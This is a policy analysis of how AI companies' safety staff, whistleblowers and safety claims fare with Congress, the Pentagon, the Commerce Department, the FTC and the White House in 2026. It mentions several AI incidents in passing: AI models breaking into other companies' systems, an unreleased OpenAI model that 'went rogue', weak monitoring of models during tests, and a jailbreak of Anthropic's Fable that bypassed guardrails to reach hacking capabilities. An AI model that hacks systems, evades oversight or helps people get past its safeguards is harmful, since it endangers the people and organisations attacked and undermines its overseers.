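Safety staff can tell legislators what a company leaves out. According to the October letter from House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported the warnings, but OpenAI had not mentioned them when it answered Casar's questions on 31 August.

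Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that without such insiders, companies largely control what the public learns about their safety incidents. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) takes the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral, but the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking out even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

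Ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report violations of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that this didn't help them, because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. Confidentiality agreements could also stop them from speaking. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

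California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak would have a good claim to protection, while a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably would not. The law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it may not cover a conversation with METR.

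Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover more people, protecting current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November.

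Anthropic's position appears to have changed. In 2024 it asked California to narrow the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, but its 2026 federal draft would require developers to protect whistleblowers, Baker Botts reports. Menin's proposal in New York goes further by giving whistleblowers a share of the penalties from violations they report. That might make up for lost equity or salary, but only if the company had broken a rule and the city fined it.

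None of these laws would make retaliation easy to prove, because a company can almost always give another reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did with Beiermeister and again with the three researchers. A court could at least demand the records behind that reason, something employees and newspapers usually can't do.

### OpenAI's influence and the demand for rules

Congress kept listening to OpenAI after 2024. Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, a year after the Superalignment team closed. According to CNBC (2026), Lehane said in September 2026, the same month Hawley and Blumenthal sent their letters, that he had met a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act on Capitol Hill to support its system of licensed evaluators. The bill's sponsors are Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. A meeting with Trahan would be more surprising, because it would mean OpenAI had kept its access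 even to a member who had publicly questioned how it treated whistleblowers.

OpenAI has faced more hostile questions since 2024, but some had nothing to do with safety staff. For example, Comer (2026), the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked OpenAI in May 2026 for a briefing on conflicts of interest among its directors and officers. Nobody appears to have published a count of OpenAI's meetings with legislators before and after its safety teams broke up, so a small loss of access could have gone unnoticed.

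There is even less evidence that OpenAI lost influence over the content of rules. It got the veto it wanted on SB 1047, even though two of its former researchers had told the bill's author, Scott Wiener, in a letter that it was arguing in bad faith. Wiener already disagreed with OpenAI, so the letter probably gave him another argument without changing his opinion. Showing a loss of influence would require a case in which a legislator planned to accept one of OpenAI's requests but changed her mind after a departure. No such case is publicly known.

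The claim that departures raise demand for regulation has better support. Coxon's resignation prompted several members to call publicly for new rules, and legislators have used former staff as witnesses. Grassley's bill is the clearest link between departures and proposed legislation. It addresses former OpenAI staff's complaints, and he introduced it nine months after writing to the company about them. But he has promoted whistleblower laws for decades and might have proposed this one anyway.

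By the end of 2026, public opinion also gave lawmakers a strong reason to act. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Local opposition to data centres probably explains some of that figure, and few of those voters were probably thinking about OpenAI's safety teams.

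Most of the Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in 2026 could not make it answer. That changes in January, when their party takes control of the committees. Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee could then subpoena OpenAI's records of the October dismissals and question the three researchers under oath. It could also ask every frontier developer how many safety staff have left and what they warned about.

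## How the White House and federal agencies have treated AI companies' safety claims

In 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's products from its supply chain, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic talks about safety more than most developers, and it had the most trouble with the Trump administration that year. But it also backed state laws that the White House opposed and refused contract terms that OpenAI accepted, so its reputation for safety may not be the reason.

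### The charge of regulatory capture

Several of Trump's advisers distrusted warnings about AI before they took office. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, later Trump's AI and crypto adviser, said on his podcast in 2023 that leading AI companies would push for rules only they could meet. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that he also suggested companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

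In October 2025, Sacks criticised "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that warned about unpredictable AI systems. Sacks called it "fearmongering" that harmed AI start-ups, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*. He also accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture" strategy and of using state laws to bring in AI regulation by the back door. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vance. In a blog post, Amodei agreed that AI will bring both benefits and harms, and that policy should maximise the benefits and minimise the harms.

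Sacks objected to an essay and to Anthropic's support for state laws, not to its researchers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have safety researchers, but Kahn writes that Trump officials have attacked no other technology company this way. Employing safety researchers therefore can't be enough to provoke such hostility. Safety researchers may still contribute to it, because their findings give a company more to warn about.

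In a leaked message to staff in March 2026, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it hadn't donated to Trump or praised him, had supported regulation, had told the truth about issues such as job losses, and had kept its limits on military use. None of these reasons concerns the size or quality of a safety team. Kahn thinks Amodei's explanation is probably right. Amodei was writing in anger and later apologised for his tone, but outsiders can check some of what he wrote. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has become the largest single donor to a pro-Trump political committee.

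Anthropic had less access than its competitors, but it still had some. The White House didn't invite Amodei to a dinner for technology leaders in September 2025, a month before Sacks's accusation, but he joined Trump on a trip to Japan that autumn.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The talks collapsed in late February 2026, and OpenAI announced the same day that it would take over the role, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026). OpenAI's contract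 allowed "any lawful purpose" and stated that current US laws or policies already ruled out both uses.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

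| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, in August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, on 25 September |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No |

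The appeals court accepted that Claude might be unreliable in military use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials worried that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to change the model through updates, and notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

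This was mainly a disagreement over who decides how the military uses a product. A developer with no safety researchers could insist on the same two limits, while OpenAI, which employed such researchers, accepted weaker wording. But permitted uses and safety work are hard to separate completely, because safety staff help train models to refuse some requests. If a government customer can treat a refusal as a security risk, a safeguard that works as intended may count against the company that built it. In a brief on 20 October, seventeen former national security officials similarly argued that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

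There is also evidence of hostility to Anthropic itself. Trump said the company consisted of "leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic". In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the Pentagon had acted on "a desire to make a public example" of the company. The appeals court agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's statements and that the Pentagon's action had harmed the company. But it found "no causal connection" between the statements and the action, because the contract talks had failed. The former officials pointed out that Hegseth announced his decision four days before making the formal determination, and took this as a sign that he found the reasons afterwards.

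On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, still gave permitted uses as the reason. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic describes. He didn't complain about Anthropic's safety research. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which makes an urgent danger less plausible, though the military may have had no quick replacement. A company can evidently keep supplying officials who distrust it if they need its product.

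*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank backed the Pentagon against Anthropic in their litigation, citing the company's statements about the threats that frontier models pose. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of these two competitors, including Google's chief scientist, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

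Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

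### The June export controls

By spring 2026, some officials had begun to take AI's dangers more seriously. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributed the change to a new frontier model. In May, Michael called Anthropic's Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find flaws in software. Anthropic had given such warnings for years, but believing them also gave officials a reason to restrict its products.

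The administration intervened in June, after the discovery of a jailbreak for Fable, a version of Mythos built for wider commercial use. The jailbreak could let users bypass the guardrails that blocked access to Mythos's full hacking capabilities. The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei refused. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed export controls, which Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described as effectively a licensing regime, and Anthropic took both models offline. An administration official told Politico that "you can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and then be surprised when the government gets involved.

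Anthropic said the jailbreak unlocked only some of Mythos's capabilities. More than 100 independent cybersecurity experts agreed that the controls were unjustified, arguing that other AI models already offered what the jailbreak exposed. Kahn thinks the company was probably right on the technical question. But officials found its warnings about Mythos more convincing than its reassurances about Fable. If a reputation for safety mainly made a company more believable, it should have helped with both the warnings and the reassurances.

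Anthropic's safety staff did gain access to the government during this dispute. The company sent Logan Graham of the Frontier Red Team, head of safeguards Dave Orr and security researcher Nicholas Carlini to Washington to meet US cybersecurity officials. Anthropic began working with the government and several other companies on a common way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is. The Commerce Department said on 26 June that it would relax the controls on Mythos. It lifted the controls on Fable four days later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's guardrails.

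This is probably the best example of safety staff helping a company with the executive branch. But Anthropic had also put its co-founder Tom Brown and its new head of policy, Sarah Heck, in charge of negotiating with the White House. Kahn suggests the company had realised late that the objections were as much political as technical. The stronger guardrails might also have been enough without any meetings.

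OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on the same day that Commerce relaxed the Mythos controls. Anthropic also had to hold back a model, but it was ordered to do so after refusing a request. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, or they may not have needed to issue an order because OpenAI had already agreed.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency was also looking into METR, which has since started assessing Anthropic from the inside. The investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that accident can't have prompted it.

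The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. These are compulsory requests for evidence that can come before a lawsuit. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined further comment, so the public knows their contents only from an anonymous source.

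Staffing isn't on the published list. It could still come up, because an investigator who asks why a safeguard failed will probably want to know who was responsible for it.

AI companies' marketing materials matter because the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions, and it doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. Suppose a developer tells customers on its website that it tests every model for dangerous hacking skills before release, but its safety team's records show that it released two of its last ten models untested. The FTC could use those records to show that the claim was false. Records showing that the company had tested all ten models would be its best defence.

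Many safety claims would be harder to use in this way. A statement to a senator, or a long framework written for specialists, may never have influenced a customer. The companies that AI models broke into hadn't necessarily relied on the developers' promises either. For those cases, the FTC could more naturally use its power over unfair practices, which covers substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. It could bring the same kind of case against a developer that had made no safety claims. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has already acted against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure consumers' data.

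The investigation could eventually lead to a settlement that affects staffing. FTC settlements in data-security cases have commonly required a company to put a named employee in charge of its security programme and to undergo outside assessments every two years. The agency could ask an AI developer for something similar.

The FTC confirmed the investigation but did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). By 19 October it was reportedly planning to question senior executives and send demands to outside AI organisations, possibly including METR.

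Anthropic received an FTC demand despite its reputation for safety, though no outsider has compared its 50-page demand with OpenAI's. Google and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their models, but the reported demands went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC may have started with the two companies that make the most safety claims, or with the incidents it considered most serious. Eight state attorneys general separately sued OpenAI that week over the effects of its consumer product, ChatGPT, on young people.

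Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already shown his distrust of the companies' motives by dismissing talk of an exemption from competition law as "moat digging". Agreements between competitors to limit supply are suspect under competition law. If the three leading developers agreed to release nothing new for six months, customers would have less choice, even if the pause made everyone safer. The exemption in the annual defence bill would not permit such a pause, because it covers only sharing information about certain threats, such as loss of control over AI systems, according to NDTV Profit.

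Ferguson's suspicion resembles Sacks's, but he directed it at AI companies in general, so a larger safety team would do little to remove it. He doesn't treat accidents as trivial, though, and suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when agents they instruct during cybersecurity tests hack someone else.

### The White House accord

Amodei and the heads of five other companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, four days after the appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon evidently didn't prevent it from joining the accord.

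AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that the 308-word agreement calls for advanced AI developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. The administration's voluntary approach also includes outside reviewers. The request for internal teams is the closest the administration has come to asking for safety staff, but a company could probably satisfy it by renaming an existing group. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the agreement was "no substitute for hard law" and left companies a lot of freedom.

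Staffing doesn't seem to have affected who signed the pledge. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and xAI had ignored Olson's request for a count of its safety staff, but both accepted the same text as Anthropic. Safety teams may not have had much influence on that text either. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, links to another Semafor article about how Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, shaped the pledge. If he did, his earlier efforts to win over Trump explain his influence better than safety work does. Those efforts included a $1 million donation to the inauguration fund and a board seat for one of Trump's allies.

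Signing did not end the FTC's investigation, which the agency confirmed the next day. The administration may rely heavily on such cases. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to review AI's risks and the existing laws. Clayton had argued a few days earlier that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Ferguson is a member, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports.

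### Former officials as another route to standing

A company can also try to gain standing by hiring people whom officials already know. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Ball, who had proposed private certification of AI developers, to lead a new policy team. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, calls him the architect of Trump's AI Action Plan. In November OpenAI added former army secretary Dan Driscoll as a senior adviser on national security, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI наняла экс-министра армии США Дэна Дрисколла*, citing Bloomberg. Driscoll left the government in August after disagreements with Hegseth, so he may not improve the company's standing with the Pentagon's current leadership.

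At first, Anthropic hired former Biden officials, including Ben Buchanan, who helped design the administration's export controls on AI technology, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that these hires irritated Trump officials working on AI. The company then nearly hired a Republican as its top government relations official, but promoted Heck instead. Kelly's rare expertise in how governments test AI models apparently mattered less to these officials than who had appointed her.

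Anthropic later changed course. It appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board and hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks the movement of people between government and business, puts the company's federal lobbying spending at $3.53 million for the first half of 2026.

It is hard to say whether such hires work. The export controls ended while Heck, who had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, was helping lead the negotiations, but the Pentagon did not change its position. Zuckerberg's efforts had limits too, since he failed to persuade Trump to drop the government's competition case against Meta.

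OpenAI may even have lost standing because of its technical staff. 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report, describes how researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with legislators in several states. A source close to the administration complained that the researchers had emasculated OpenAI and that it no longer led in shaping policy. This is one anonymous opinion, reported second-hand, and the researchers weren't all safety staff. If it is accurate, the company's new position pleased state legislators but annoyed the White House, even with Ball in charge of a policy team.

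### The European Commission and government testers

The European Commission can ask about safety staff more directly. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models, and fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promised adequate staffing, so the Commission could ask whether they kept that promise. It has already asked X similar questions about its moderators. A company's political standing in Washington should matter less in such an inquiry, because the Commission can compare the company's answer with a written commitment.

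Government testing institutes give safety staff another kind of access to government. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models with developers' cooperation. Testers need people inside a company who can explain how a model works and fix the faults testers find, so safety staff probably deal with them more often than lobbyists do. These contacts now depend more on cooperation because the Trump administration cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government.

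However, testers don't write the rules, and more senior officials can overrule them. In late September 2026, the US government barred OpenAI and Anthropic from sharing new models with Britain, according to 72news.ru. If that report is right, the ban treated the two companies alike, and neither company's safety team could prevent it.
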